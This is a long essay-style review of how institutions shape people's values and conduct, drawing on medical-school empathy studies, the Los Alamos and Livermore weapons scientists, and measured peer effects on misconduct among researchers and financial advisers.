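*The Fate of Idealism in Medical School* (1958) suggests that some of these losses are temporary. The sociologists Howard Becker and Blanche Geer based it on long periods observing students at the University of Kansas. New students arrived wanting to help people. They soon found that they had more to learn than they could manage, so they put their larger hopes aside and concentrated on what the faculty would test. In the clinical years they often talked about patients as cases to learn from, which sounded cynical to outsiders. As graduation approached, they began to talk about helping people again, now with a better idea of what a doctor can do.

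On this account, students became cynical because they had exams to pass and superiors to satisfy, and their cynicism faded as they approached graduation. A survey halfway through the course would show that idealism had dropped since entry, but not whether the drop would last. Feudtner and colleagues surveyed students in their third and fourth years, when many would have been near the low point that Becker and Geer describe.

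The El Paso figures show how much the timing of a survey can matter. The class of 2014 averaged 109.9 on the Jefferson scale on arrival, 98.4 at the start of fourth year and 106.8 at graduation. A researcher who stopped at the start of fourth year would have reported a fall of 11.5 points, or about one standard deviation. By graduation, the fall since arrival was 3.1 points and no longer statistically significant. But 51 students responded at the low point and only 32 at graduation, so part of the recovery may reflect which students responded. Scores for the classes of 2018 and 2019 also dipped and partly recovered, while those for 2016 and 2017 rose early and stayed above their starting level.

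*Moral judgement development during medical student clinical training* describes a similar course in students' own words. When they first entered the hospital, they were eager to belong, went along with what they saw and began to doubt their moral judgement. By their final year, most had reconciled their experiences with their ideals and were planning how they would practise.

Students who say they have recovered their ideals may not have recovered the same ones. A graduate with "more informed" ideals may have learned that medicine cannot cure everyone. Before medical school, she would probably have accepted this as a reason to change her expectations. She may also have stopped objecting to things that would once have shocked her. These two changes are hard to distinguish in Becker and Geer's account, because nobody asked the students on arrival which compromises they would consider acceptable.

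The recovery may also be short-lived, because new graduates become residents and are again junior members of a team. All seven studies of residents in Neumann and colleagues' review found that empathy fell during residency, but Colliver and colleagues found that average ratings in residency were similar to those in medical school. Even a temporary loss of idealism can have lasting effects if people make a major decision during it, as the law students did when they accepted jobs at firms.

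### Attempts to counter the hidden curriculum

Most of the programmes with measured results try to help students resist the hidden curriculum. At Robert Wood Johnson Medical School, students on clinical rotations blogged about their experiences, talked through significant events and discussed fiction and film. Clinical Correlations' *Does Medical School Erode Student Empathy?* reports that this raised their empathy scores. At the University of Navarra in Spain, students attended a four-hour workshop in each of six clinical rotations and wrote reflections afterwards. *Increase in self-reported empathy during medical school training* (Díez, Rodríguez-Díez and colleagues, 2025) found that their self-rated empathy rose over the six-year course.

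*Can teaching serious illness communication skills foster multidimensional empathy?* tested a course on talking to seriously ill patients. Among the 98 students who completed every questionnaire, the average Jefferson score rose from 111.4 to 113.9, an effect size of 0.25, and was still at that level three to six months later. The clearest gain was on statements about seeing things from the patient's point of view. Hojat, who also worked on a study of such exercises, told American Medical News that the exercises need to be a continuing part of students' education for the effect to last.

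These gains are about as large as the average fall that Colliver and colleagues calculated, so they would matter if real and lasting. But the Navarra study and the communication course compared students only with their own earlier scores. After a course on empathy, students also know which answers their teachers hope to see. The El Paso school had no parallel class on a traditional course, and its six classes differed by up to 15 points on arrival, more than most of the changes researchers are trying to explain.

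If Hafferty and Franks are right, teaching students is also the less promising approach, because students learn more from watching senior doctors at work. Colliver and colleagues suggest that medical educators worry less about empathy, which is hard to define, and concentrate on modelling good behaviour towards patients. Observers could check whether senior doctors do this. A school could then train the senior doctors on some wards but not others, assign students to wards at random, and compare how the students treat patients a year later.

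## Weapons scientists at Los Alamos and Livermore

Medical students may lose some of their idealism in training, but their work keeps the same purpose because there are always patients to treat. By contrast, many of the physicists who built the first atomic bomb had joined to make sure Nazi Germany did not get one first, and that danger disappeared before they finished. Almost all of them carried on, and some employees of frontier labs now compare their own position with that of the physicists. Four decades later, an anthropologist studied the designers at Livermore, a weapons laboratory in California. Most had come for the physics, the pay or the freedom, but they shared a belief that their weapons kept the peace.

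### Fear of a German bomb

Los Alamos opened in New Mexico in 1943 as the design laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb. General Leslie Groves ran the project for the army, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, a theoretical physicist from Berkeley, directed the laboratory. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, arrived in early 1944 with a British team. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, recorded in 1989, he recalls that he hesitated for a long time over working on a bomb and, in August 1939, asked his old professor, Ludwik Wertenstein, for advice. Wertenstein said that he would not do such work himself, but that Rotblat must follow his own conscience. Germany invaded Poland days later, and Rotblat decided to help build a bomb so that Hitler, if he got one, would be afraid to use it.

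Rotblat wanted to deter Germany from using a bomb, so he would have no reason to continue if Germany was not going to have one. Other people's reasons were less definite. Edward Teller (1945), later known as the father of the hydrogen bomb, wrote in *Edward Teller’s Reply to Szilard’s Request*, "I worked because the problems interested me." He added that a sense of duty could have kept him out of the work but could not have drawn him into it.

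According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, the Germans had judged by late 1942 that an attempt to build a bomb would probably fail, but the Allies did not know this. Groves set up an intelligence operation, the Alsos Mission, to find out how far the Germans had got. By November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, had concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one in a reasonable time.

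This news spread slowly. Rotblat heard in October 1944, before the Alsos findings, because James Chadwick, the head of the British team, passed on intelligence that other scientists did not receive. Groves's biographer Stan Norris writes, in a comment on the historian Alex Wellerstein's (2012) post *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, that Groves himself was convinced only around the start of December. Groves then tried to restrict the information so that the scientists would keep working, and Norris thinks it is unclear how many of them found out.

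Everyone at Los Alamos knew that the German danger was over by 8 May 1945, when Germany surrendered. The first test took place ten weeks later, on 16 July, and the bombing of Hiroshima three weeks after that. Most people at Los Alamos therefore went on working for about three months after they knew for certain that the danger had passed. They could have guessed earlier. Rotblat had seen how enormous the American effort was, and thought it very unlikely that Germany could match it while losing the war.

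### Rotblat's departure

In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 article "Leaving the bomb project", Rotblat traces his unease to a dinner in March 1944, where Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. The Soviets were then America's allies and were losing thousands of soldiers a day against Germany. Rotblat also talked with the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who foresaw an arms race between East and West. When it became clear late in 1944 that the Germans had given up their bomb project, Rotblat asked to leave.

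The security officers then produced a thick dossier accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He could show that many of its dates were impossible, and the chief of intelligence conceded that it was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. Rotblat said instead that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

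His colleagues gave him a farewell party, but the officers had made sure he could not tell them why he was leaving. If his colleagues had known that a respected physicist was resigning because the work no longer served its purpose, some of them might have asked themselves whether they should stay.

Historians have doubts about this account, which became public only forty years after the events. According to Wellerstein, Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, argues that Rotblat was partly pushed out. Some French scientists on the project wanted to go home and see their old chief, a known Communist, and Groves was alarmed that people might carry secrets around the world. It therefore suited Chadwick to remove non-British members of the British team, and Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish citizenship. Brown also notes that Rotblat went on teaching nuclear physics for some years to people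 he knew would join the British weapons programme. Norris points out that Rotblat stayed for eight months after the remark that shocked him.

Rotblat mostly answered the last point himself. A writer who had exchanged e-mails with him reports in an obituary note in The New York Review of Books that the remark had shocked him but that the news about Germany made him leave. Brown's argument is harder to judge. Rotblat remembered Chadwick as unhappy about his request and worried about trouble with the Americans, which doesn't fit well with the idea that Chadwick wanted him gone, though Chadwick may have had mixed feelings. Rotblat also admitted in the original article that he had left out personal matters, and that these were not necessarily unimportant. He had several motives for going home, since his wife was missing, his nationality was awkward, and his reason for being there no longer applied.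 Nobody can now say whether the last would have been enough by itself.

### Why the others stayed

Rotblat drew on conversations before and long after his departure to explain why colleagues who had also feared a German bomb did not leave. The most common reason they gave was curiosity. They wanted to see whether the calculations would prove correct, and felt they should join the debate about using the bomb only after the test. Others put the matter off until the end of the war because they believed the bomb would save American lives in the fight against Japan. A third group agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these three groups together were a minority, and that most scientists at Los Alamos were content to let others decide how to use their work.

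Of these, only the argument about Japan is a reason to think the bomb should exist. The list is second-hand, however, and comes from Rotblat, who left Los Alamos. He was modest about how he differed from the rest, and wrote that he could not guarantee he would behave any better in a similar situation.

Richard Feynman, who was in his twenties at Los Alamos, gave a different explanation. He had joined because of the danger from Germany. In BBC Horizon's *Richard Feynman* (1981), he says that once he had decided to do the work, he kept trying to make it succeed, and that when Germany was defeated, "not the singlest thought came to my mind" about whether to go on. He calls his failure to reconsider immoral.

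Feynman did not reason about the matter at all, so his case is not motivated reasoning. He seems to have still cared about what the bomb would do, but for some months the work had given him no occasion to think about it. Soon after the war, in a New York restaurant, he worked out how much of the city one such bomb would destroy, and for some time he thought it senseless to build anything. This is close to value drift in the sense of a change in conduct that the earlier person would not have endorsed, although Feynman kept the value and lost only the habit of checking his reason for the work. His testimony is credible because it reflects badly on him, but it is one man's memory after 36 years.

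### Wilson's meeting

At least one group at Los Alamos did discuss the bomb's impact. Robert Wilson, who had been a pacifist before the war, ran the laboratory's research division. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert R. Wilson’s Interview*, recorded in 1982, he describes putting up notices for a meeting on the impact of "the gadget", as people at Los Alamos called the bomb. He places the meeting between January and April 1945. Oppenheimer warned him that it would get him into trouble with military intelligence and suggested he drop the idea. Wilson replied that it was none of their business and invited Oppenheimer to come.

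About twenty people met to discuss why they were still making a bomb when the war in Europe was nearly won. As Wilson remembers it, Oppenheimer dominated the discussion. He pointed out that the conference to found the United Nations would soon open in San Francisco, and he worried that the delegates might design the peace without knowing that atomic bombs were possible. The scientists already suspected that the army would try to keep the bomb secret after the war unless someone demonstrated it dramatically. They agreed to finish the bomb and demonstrate it.

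The argument was reasonable, and the people in the room could examine it for themselves, so they were not simply deferring to Oppenheimer. But they were hardly neutral judges, because accepting it let them carry on with absorbing work and Oppenheimer had great influence over them. He had seemed out of reach when Wilson was a student at Berkeley, and at Los Alamos Wilson felt himself grow taller in his presence. Thorpe and Shapin, in *Who Was J. Robert Oppenheimer*, describe his authority as charismatic and argue that it allowed him to vouch for a collegial laboratory with open communication. He showed that openness by coming to the meeting, which may have made him more persuasive. Wilson later called the group's conclusion a rationalisation.

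Later events support Wilson's description. The San Francisco conference opened on 25 April and the delegates signed the United Nations Charter on 26 June, nearly three weeks before the first test. The deadline that had justified finishing the bomb passed, and the work continued at full speed. Part of the argument still held, because the wider fear of military secrecy remained. But people who had continued only because of the conference would have had reason to meet again in June.

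Political talk was common at Los Alamos. Rotblat remembered evening gatherings of twenty or more people, sometimes including Oppenheimer and Bohr, discussing questions like whether to divide Germany after the war. They mostly avoided discussing the use of the bomb.

### Szilard's petition

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist at the project's Chicago laboratory, wrote the 1939 letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that urged the American government to start work on an atomic bomb. By the summer of 1945 he was trying to limit its use. In *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard (1945) argued that the danger of a German atomic attack had passed, and that using the bomb on Japan would be unjustified unless the United States first published its peace terms and gave Japan the chance to surrender. He and 69 colleagues at Chicago signed the final version on 17 July.

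Szilard had sent an earlier version to two other sites. In his cover letter (*Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*), he reminded his colleagues that people condemned the Germans for not protesting Nazi crimes. *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2016) recounts that many scientists at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, signed before the military stopped the petition from circulating. Teller was supposed to collect signatures at Los Alamos but did not. Groves held on to the petition until August, an official filed it as secret, and President Truman never saw it.

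Teller gave conflicting reasons for his decision. In his letter to Szilard of early July 1945, he presented it as his own and did not mention Oppenheimer. He did not believe that anyone could outlaw a single weapon, and thought that using the bomb in combat might help to convince people that the next war would be fatal. He also wrote that the accident of having built the bomb gave scientists no right to a voice in how it was used. Decades later he told the interviewer S. L. Sanger that "Oppenheimer talked me out of it" by arguing that scientists knew too little about politics to meddle. Teller said he was ashamed of having given in.

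*Martian perspectives* (Wellerstein, 2012) reports that Teller sent Oppenheimer a copy of the letter with a handwritten note, saying he believed its main points agreed with Oppenheimer's views. This suggests that Teller knew roughly what Oppenheimer thought and wanted him to know that they agreed. But "I believe" is an odd phrase for Teller to have used if Oppenheimer had just talked him into that position. The historian Robert Crease thinks that when Teller later claimed to have opposed the bombing, he was revising the past to fit the history he wished had happened. Teller had reason to wish for that history, because it made him a reluctant bystander and put the blame on Oppenheimer, against whom he had testified at a government hearing in 1954.

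Published versions of Teller's letter differ on what he would do if Szilard convinced him of the moral objections. In one he would "quit working", and in Wellerstein's he would "keep working". The first fits better with his remark that duty could keep him out of such work. If it is correct, he was at least claiming that an argument could have changed what he did.

The 1945 letter deserves more weight than a memory from decades later, but it doesn't rule out that Oppenheimer had spoken to Teller first. People often adopt an argument from a senior colleague and then present it as their own. In his 2001 memoirs, Teller tried to side with both men, writing that Szilard had been right that the scientists bore a special responsibility and that Oppenheimer had been right that they knew too little to have a valid opinion.

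If Oppenheimer did use that argument, he did not apply it to himself. In June 1945 he and three other senior physicists had advised the government that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". He could have answered that the government had asked for the panel's advice and had told its members more than it told other scientists. In the end, four scientists gave an opinion, while most of those under them never saw the petition that would have asked for theirs. One persuaded intermediary is enough to produce this effect, even if nobody else's beliefs change. The lack of signatures from Los Alamos is therefore no evidence of what people there believed. Lilli Hornig, a chemist at the laboratory, heard about the petition and thought it a good idea, but expected the military to use the bomb whatever the scientists said.

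### The war with Japan as a reason to continue

A simpler explanation for the conduct of most scientists at Los Alamos is that a physicist who joined in 1943 to help win the war could continue in June 1945 with the same aim. The United States had been at war with Japan since December 1941, before the laboratory existed, and that war continued after Germany surrendered. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History quotes Wellerstein's view that the project's goal shifted gradually, from a bomb that would deter Germany to one that America would use first against Japan. On this view, scientists such as Szilard only seem to have changed their minds, because the project's goal had changed.

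This is convincing for Szilard, and for anyone who had thought about Japan and decided that a quick end to the war justified the harm. It is less convincing for the people whose detailed testimony survives. By his own account, Feynman did not reconsider at all, so he did not substitute Japan for Germany as a reason. Wilson's group did reconsider, but he recalled that the reason they settled on concerned the United Nations. They would hardly have needed that reason if Japan had been an obvious and sufficient one.

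The new purpose also differed substantially from the old one. A scientist who agreed in 1943 to build a bomb to deter an enemy from using his own had not thereby agreed to drop one on a country that had none. Perhaps most would have agreed to that too, given how many soldiers were dying in the Pacific, but nobody asked them at the time. Selection explains little here, since Rotblat was, as far as anyone knows, the only scientist who left on these grounds.

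The original reason for the work at Los Alamos had probably stopped guiding it well before that reason lapsed. When it did lapse, a few people noticed, and by then the scientists had other reasons to continue: a persuasive director, the war and an unfinished experiment. It is less likely that idealists lost their values there, and three months would be a short time for that to happen.

Wilson, who refused all secret work after the war, thought that Oppenheimer himself had changed. He had admired Oppenheimer's campaign for international control of atomic energy, and was horrified to see him move towards a military answer to the Soviet Union. The two men quarrelled whenever they met. After the government took away Oppenheimer's security clearance in 1954, Wilson found him much more like the man he had known, and thought this was because he no longer had official responsibilities. If Wilson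 was right, the pressures of a senior position had changed Oppenheimer's views, and the change was partly reversible.

### Gusterson's fieldwork at Livermore

The government founded Livermore in 1952 as its second laboratory for designing nuclear weapons. By the 1980s the work had become a permanent career and a controversial one. In 1982 police arrested more than a thousand protesters at the gates. Hugh Gusterson had been an anti-nuclear activist in San Francisco. He once debated a Livermore scientist at a local high school and was struck by how much he liked the man and how sincerely the man believed in his work. In 1987, as a graduate student in anthropology, he moved to Livermore to do fieldwork among the scientists. His book *Nuclear Rites* appeared in 1996.

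He found a range of political views among the weapons scientists. MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture* reports that three-quarters of them were active Christians, and that an unexpected number were liberals who had opposed the Vietnam War and the policies of Presidents Reagan and Bush. They had taken the job largely because it offered good funding and freedom to do research, and one called the laboratory "the ultimate toy shop". A university post would have meant lower pay, constant grant applications and the struggle for tenure, and a company would have restricted what they could study.

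Weapons scientists tended to justify their work in the same way, whatever their politics. MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997), a critical review of the book, explains that many believed nuclear weapons were such a powerful deterrent that nobody would ever use them. On this view, designing warheads was better than making napalm, which armies buy to burn people. A liberal could therefore march against the Vietnam War and design warheads without feeling any contradiction.

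### Clearance, secrecy and nuclear tests

Gusterson argues that the laboratory formed this outlook in its recruits in a series of steps, much as a society turns young people into adults through rites of passage. Yee (1998), in a review of *Nuclear Rites*, describes the first step, the investigation for a "Q clearance", which gives access to nuclear secrets. A newcomer who passes joins a small, trusted circle. The clearance also gives people a reason to watch their own behavior, and some avoided peace activists' meetings, for example, because attending might look suspicious.

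After that, the scientists could not discuss their work with outsiders, including their families. One wife learned what her husband's project was only when she sat in on his interview with Gusterson. A doctor or lawyer with doubts can describe the problem at home to someone with no stake in the profession, but Livermore's designers could talk freely about the details only with colleagues, who had all made the same choice. Secrecy also made leaving harder, because a scientist might be unable to show a new employer most of his work.

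The second step was to take part in a nuclear test. Designers had to solve very hard technical problems for each test, and success showed that they could make a terrifying device do exactly what they had predicted. Gusterson thinks this sense of mastery spread to the politics of the weapons, so that the test became a "symbolic simulation" of deterrence. This is a plausible account of how confidence grows, and it would explain why people who understood physics so well felt sure about a matter outside physics. The tests would not justify that confidence, though, because a warhead working as calculated is not evidence of how frightened leaders will behave in a crisis.

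The scientists rarely spoke of what the weapons would do to people, and Gusterson noticed that they described human bodies in technical terms, as components acted on by blast waves and flying glass. He compares three who had watched explosions above ground. The first called the result interesting and spectacular. The second was stunned, felt a physical heaviness and had lasting misgivings, but stayed. The third crouched in terror and wet himself, and eventually gave up weapons work. Three cases are weak evidence about causes, but the United States moved its tests underground in 1963, so designers recruited later could not have had that experience.

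### Apprenticeship and the end of testing

In the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test*, Gusterson looks back on his fieldwork and describes testing as the laboratory's system of apprenticeship. Young designers learned from experienced ones by preparing a test, and the outcome determined their place in the hierarchy. The skill they learned was partly judgement that no textbook contained. Designers trained this way were also likely to absorb their seniors' view that good judgement came from testing, and that a reliable arsenal therefore needed more tests.

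This view mattered a great deal politically in the 1980s, when pressure for a test ban was growing. Livermore argued that without tests nobody could be sure that ageing weapons still worked. The one public dissenter inside the laboratory was Ray Kidder, a veteran designer, who wrote a report for Congress arguing that experienced designers could keep the weapons reliable by remaking them as they aged.

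In 1992 Congress imposed a moratorium on nuclear tests. The following May the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, invited the laboratory directors to argue for further tests and three physicists, including Kidder, to argue against them. The meeting went badly for the directors. On the second afternoon one of them offered to keep the weapons reliable without tests if the laboratories received the same resources as before. The government agreed, and paid for giant lasers and supercomputers on which designers could simulate explosions. The programme cost $4.5 billion a year at first and later more than $8 billion.

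Gusterson observes that within a decade the laboratory went from insisting that tests were essential to saying that they were not, and built a consensus among its staff for the new position. The directors made their offer before most of the new machines existed, so those machines cannot have been the evidence that changed minds there. But once politicians had ruled out testing, a designer could consistently think that tests were best and that simulation was much better than nothing, so the change does not necessarily show that designers believed whatever kept them employed.

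Individual scientists' views also changed less completely than the laboratory's public position. Gusterson told MIT News that the debate had split Livermore by generation. Older scientists still thought they needed to explode bombs, while younger ones believed that simulation could replace some aspects of testing. In 1995 a senior designer, since retired, told Gusterson that an inexperienced designer with a computer code was like a drunk driver, wrongly convinced of his own good judgement. Each generation trusted the method it had trained with. As the older designers retired, the average view would have moved towards simulation even if no one had changed their mind.

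### The limits of an ethnography

Gusterson writes that the laboratory reshapes its employees' identities and "molds their fears, their joys, and their excitements", in passages reproduced by the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organisation. Confirming this would require knowing what the recruits feared and enjoyed before they arrived, but he met most of them years later. Secrecy also prevented him from observing them at work, so he relied mainly on interviews. When a designer said he had come to see the importance of deterrence, Gusterson could not check whether the designer had believed in it all along.

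Selection, rather than value drift, could explain why the laboratory's scientists accepted weapons work. A physicist who thinks nuclear weapons are evil does not apply to Livermore, and one who comes to think so may leave. The liberals Gusterson met there were those who could accept the work. Their presence shows that the laboratory did not choose people by party, but many Americans opposed the Vietnam War while believing in deterrence, so these liberals may have believed in it before they arrived.

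Donald King, an administrator who left and joined the anti-nuclear movement, thought that most employees had taken the job because they needed work and the pay was good, and had never given its morality much thought. If so, employees may have learned to talk about deterrence when a visitor asks, even though it isn't why they stay. King, like Rotblat, was judging colleagues he had left. But his impression and Gusterson's can both be true if recruits arrived with no settled view and adopted that of their seniors.

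Long fieldwork can show how such an outlook could pass from one person to the next. A survey would have recorded the designers' belief in deterrence, but would probably have missed the wife who did not know what her husband did, or how a test raised a young scientist's standing. Gusterson also printed fourteen pages of comments on the book by nine of the people in it, including laboratory workers and activists, giving them a chance to object to his interpretation.

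The fieldwork seems to have changed Gusterson as well. For years he had expected to die in a nuclear war, but by 1996, according to MIT News, he regarded the designers' work as honourable. The reviewer in MIT Technology Review, who had written a book about another weapons site, valued his sympathy for the designers but complained that he would not say whether they were right. An activist who lives for two years among likeable opponents may learn that he had misjudged them, or may just find them harder to condemn. An outsider cannot tell which has happened, even when the activist is an anthropologist. Gusterson remained critical enough to ask, in 2015, how anyone could know that the untested weapons worked.

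### A purpose that lapsed and a purpose that people learned

Rotblat could tell when his reason for building the bomb no longer held, because he had worked it out himself before he started and it depended on whether Germany might build one. A Livermore designer who learned the case for deterrence on the job had no comparable test, since each year without a nuclear war counted as a success and only a war could have proved the theory wrong. People who learn their purpose from colleagues are also likely to learn from them what would count as a reason to stop, and people at Livermore had little occasion to discuss such reasons.

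In the early 1990s, however, Livermore was in nearly the same position as Los Alamos in May 1945. The Soviet Union, the main country its weapons were meant to deter, fell apart in 1991, and Gusterson writes that there was no longer any need for new weapons. Designers could reply that Russia still had thousands of warheads, just as the physicists of 1945 could point to Japan. But when Gusterson described the mood at the laboratory in 1996, he said the scientists most feared disappearing as a community.

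## Measured effects of mentors and co-workers on conduct

Hugh Gusterson could not tell whether Livermore had changed its weapons designers or had attracted people who already agreed with it. Researchers who study scientists and financial advisers have tried to separate those explanations by measurement. They have mostly measured conduct, which shows up in complaints, publications and grant records, while changes in values usually go unrecorded.

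### Why influence is hard to measure

If a careless supervisor's students are also careless, they may have learned it from the supervisor. But careless students may also look for a supervisor who will not check their work, and supervisors may choose students who resemble them. Will Gerken, a finance professor who studies fraud, calls this second possibility the "birds of a feather" explanation in the University of Kentucky's *Gatton Prof Finds Financial Fraud Can Be Contagious*.

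People who work together also face the same pressures. If a department promotes whoever publishes most, a supervisor and a student may both cut corners without either influencing the other. If they do influence each other, a survey that questions both at once cannot show whose conduct changed first. Economists call this the reflection problem because a person and their mirror image also move together.

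A convincing study would need people who did not choose their colleagues, a comparison group under the same pressures, and a record of how the colleagues behaved before they all met, none of which a one-off survey about mentoring has.

### Mentoring and scientists' misbehaviour

Anderson and colleagues (2007) examined how mentoring and training in responsible research conduct relate to scientists' misbehaviour. They used a 2002 survey of biomedical and social scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which drew replies from 1,479 of 4,160 early-career researchers and 1,768 of 3,600 mid-career researchers. The analysis covered eight kinds of problematic behaviour, including mishandling data, misusing funds and cutting corners. The milder kinds are common. In a survey of more than 3,000 NIH-funded scientists described in The Scientist, 27.5% admitted to inadequate record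 keeping in the previous three years and 15.3% to deleting outlying data points, while few admitted to fabrication or plagiarism.

Early-career scientists had lower odds of misbehaving if their mentors had guided them on ethics, research or personal matters, and higher odds if their mentors had advised them on financial issues or professional survival. Among mid-career scientists, mentoring on ethics was associated with fewer policy breaches.

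Survival advice could do harm because a mentor who explains how to keep a grant may also convey which rules successful people ignore, much as the hidden curriculum does in hospitals. But a scientist whose funding is about to run out has more reason both to ask for such advice and to cut corners. Anderson and colleagues adjusted for gender, field, type of doctorate and whether it came from abroad, but these adjustments would not remove differences in funding pressure.

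Early-career scientists who had received ethics training were more likely to report problems in how they handled data. LabOnline's headline, *Lecturing on ethics leads to misconduct* (2007), presented the training as the cause. But the training may have made people better at recognising their own lapses, or troubled laboratories may have sent more people for training. Anyone who finds these explanations more plausible than the headline has reason to be equally careful about survival advice, because the evidence is of the same kind.

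A much larger Dutch survey later found weaker links. Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues (2022), in *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors*, asked 6,813 researchers about "responsible" and "survival" mentoring. Respondents also rated, from 1 (never) to 7 (always), how often they had engaged in eleven questionable practices, such as leaving a study's flaws out of a paper. A one-standard-deviation increase in survival mentoring was associated with an average rating 0.04 points higher, and the same increase in responsible mentoring was associated with an average rating 0.02 points lower. Differences this small can be statistically significant in a sample this large, but they hardly matter in practice.

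Neither kind of mentoring predicted whether a researcher frequently engaged in at least one of the practices, as 51.3% did. A one-standard-deviation increase in pressure to publish was associated with 22% higher odds of doing so. Mentoring did not predict fabrication or falsification either, although those estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. An estimated 8.3% of respondents had fabricated or falsified something in the previous three years.

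The Dutch analysis may understate mentors' effect on conduct. It compared researchers who were equally committed to scientific norms and thought equally well of their colleagues' standards. If good mentors improve conduct mainly by strengthening students' commitment to those norms, this comparison hides much of their effect. The response rate, about 21% at the institutions where the researchers could calculate it, also adds doubt.

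### The supervisor's example

People's descriptions of their mentors are a weak measure, because someone who is unhappy at work may judge everything about it harshly. In *Leaving academia*, a study of why people abandon PhDs, respondents who thought poorly of their research climate also tended to see more questionable practices and report worse supervision. These correlations were weak to moderate.

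In *Biomedical supervisors' role modeling of open science practices*, Haven, Abunijela and Hildebrand (2023) studied 211 pairs of PhD students and supervisors at four Dutch university medical centres, checking whether each had made the data behind their papers public. A student's paper had 4.6 times the odds of coming with public data if the supervisor had ever shared data. Because only about 5% of the students' papers came with public data, this means that the students of data-sharing supervisors were roughly four times as likely to share. But the finding is based on 34 papers, and the true odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.9 to 11.4.

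Haven and colleagues also found that students had about twice the odds of publishing open access (free for anyone to read) if their supervisors did so more often than the national average. This gap shrank and was no longer statistically significant after they adjusted for institution, so part of it probably came from the shared environment. The result for data sharing held after the same adjustment, but it could still reflect a shared subject, because students usually work in their supervisor's area and geneticists can publish data more easily than researchers who must protect patients' privacy. Students may also influence their supervisors, since PhD students lead many of the campaigns for open science.

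Random assignment can remove these doubts. *Biomedical doctoral students' research practices when facing dilemmas* (Nguyen, Sharp and colleagues, 2023) reports two randomised trials in which 630 PhD students read short comic strips about a fictional student. In one strip, Maria wonders whether to name her head of department as an author of a paper he had nothing to do with, because his name would help get it into a leading journal. In the first trial, half the participants also read that a more experienced researcher had made the bad choice in a similar situation. In the second, half read that the supervisor did not object. Participants then marked their preference on a scale from −5 (definitely good practice) to +5 (definitely bad practice).

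Among participants who read nothing about a senior colleague, 37% preferred the bad practice. The experienced researcher's example raised the average score by 0.17 points and the supervisor's permission raised it by 0.79, but neither increase was statistically significant. The effect of the supervisor's permission could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 0.38 to a rise of 1.94, so the trial does not show that supervisors are harmless. Nguyen and colleagues dealt with the problem of selection, but they left out most of what gives a supervisor influence. Reading a sentence about an imaginary supervisor is a far weaker influence than working for years under a real one who will write the student's references.

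### Financial advisers who gained new colleagues in a merger

The most convincing evidence on conduct comes from outside science. American firms must report customers' written complaints about financial advisers to the regulator, which creates a long record of individual misconduct. Dimmock, Gerken and Graham (2018), in *Is Fraud Contagious?*, used this record to study advisers whose co-workers changed because their firms merged.

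When two firms merge, their branches in the same city often combine, so the advisers there gain colleagues they did not choose. Suppose the first firm has branches in Atlanta and Boston, and only its Atlanta advisers have a history of misconduct. It merges with a second firm whose advisers in both cities have clean records. The second firm's Atlanta advisers now work beside people with a history of misconduct, while its Boston advisers do not.

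Dimmock and colleagues compared the later conduct of groups like these two. Both groups came from the same firm and went through the same merger, so the firm's pay scheme and its reasons for merging cannot explain a difference between them. The new colleagues' misconduct also took place before the two sides met, which solves the reflection problem.

In *How One Bad Employee Can Corrupt a Whole Team*, Dimmock and Gerken (2018) report that financial advisers who gained colleagues with a history of misconduct were 37% more likely to commit misconduct themselves. They counted only complaints that led to a settlement of at least $10,000 or a loss in arbitration. They calculate that each case of misconduct led to another 0.59 cases through its effect on co-workers.

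The absolute risk remained low. In an earlier draft of the paper, Dimmock, Gerken and Graham (2015) report that 1.8% of advisers committed misconduct in the three years after a merger. A 37% increase would raise that rate to about 2.5%. *Misconduct and market implications* (2026) lists influence as one of several causes, along with advisers' personal characteristics and the effects of the firm.

The draft covers 483 mergers between 1999 and 2011 and tests several other explanations. To check whether the result only reflected some cities having more fraud, Dimmock and colleagues compared branches of one firm within a single county, and the result held. They also assigned advisers at random to imaginary new branches 5,000 times, and no run produced an effect even half as large as the real one. About one in eight advisers at the acquired firms left after the merger, which could have biased the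 result if honest advisers were leaving branches that had gained dishonest ones, but the draft reports evidence that departures did not bias it.

Supervisors do not seem to have driven the effect. At the new branch, a supervisor with a history of misconduct made no significant difference beyond that of the other co-workers, and the result barely changed when Dimmock and colleagues left all supervisors out of the data. Only about 6% of advisers were qualified to supervise, so the study could have missed a modest effect. Still, the best evidence that colleagues change one another's conduct concerns people of roughly equal rank and shows little about the influence of senior figures.

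Shared background may strengthen the influence. The effect was larger when a new colleague with a history of misconduct was within five years of the adviser's age or of the same ethnicity, which the researchers inferred from surnames. In the draft, both differences were significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%. The effect also appeared among advisers who had little in common with their new colleagues.

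Dimmock and Gerken add that bad behaviour seems easier to learn from co-workers than good behaviour. The 37% figure cannot establish this, because it is the gap between advisers whose new colleagues had a bad record and those whose new colleagues had a better one. The same gap would also appear if honest newcomers had improved the conduct of the people they joined.

### Fields that lose an eminent scientist

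Senior scientists can also affect which topics other people study. The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this idea using the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists who were still active in research. They died between 1975 and 2003, at an average age of 61.

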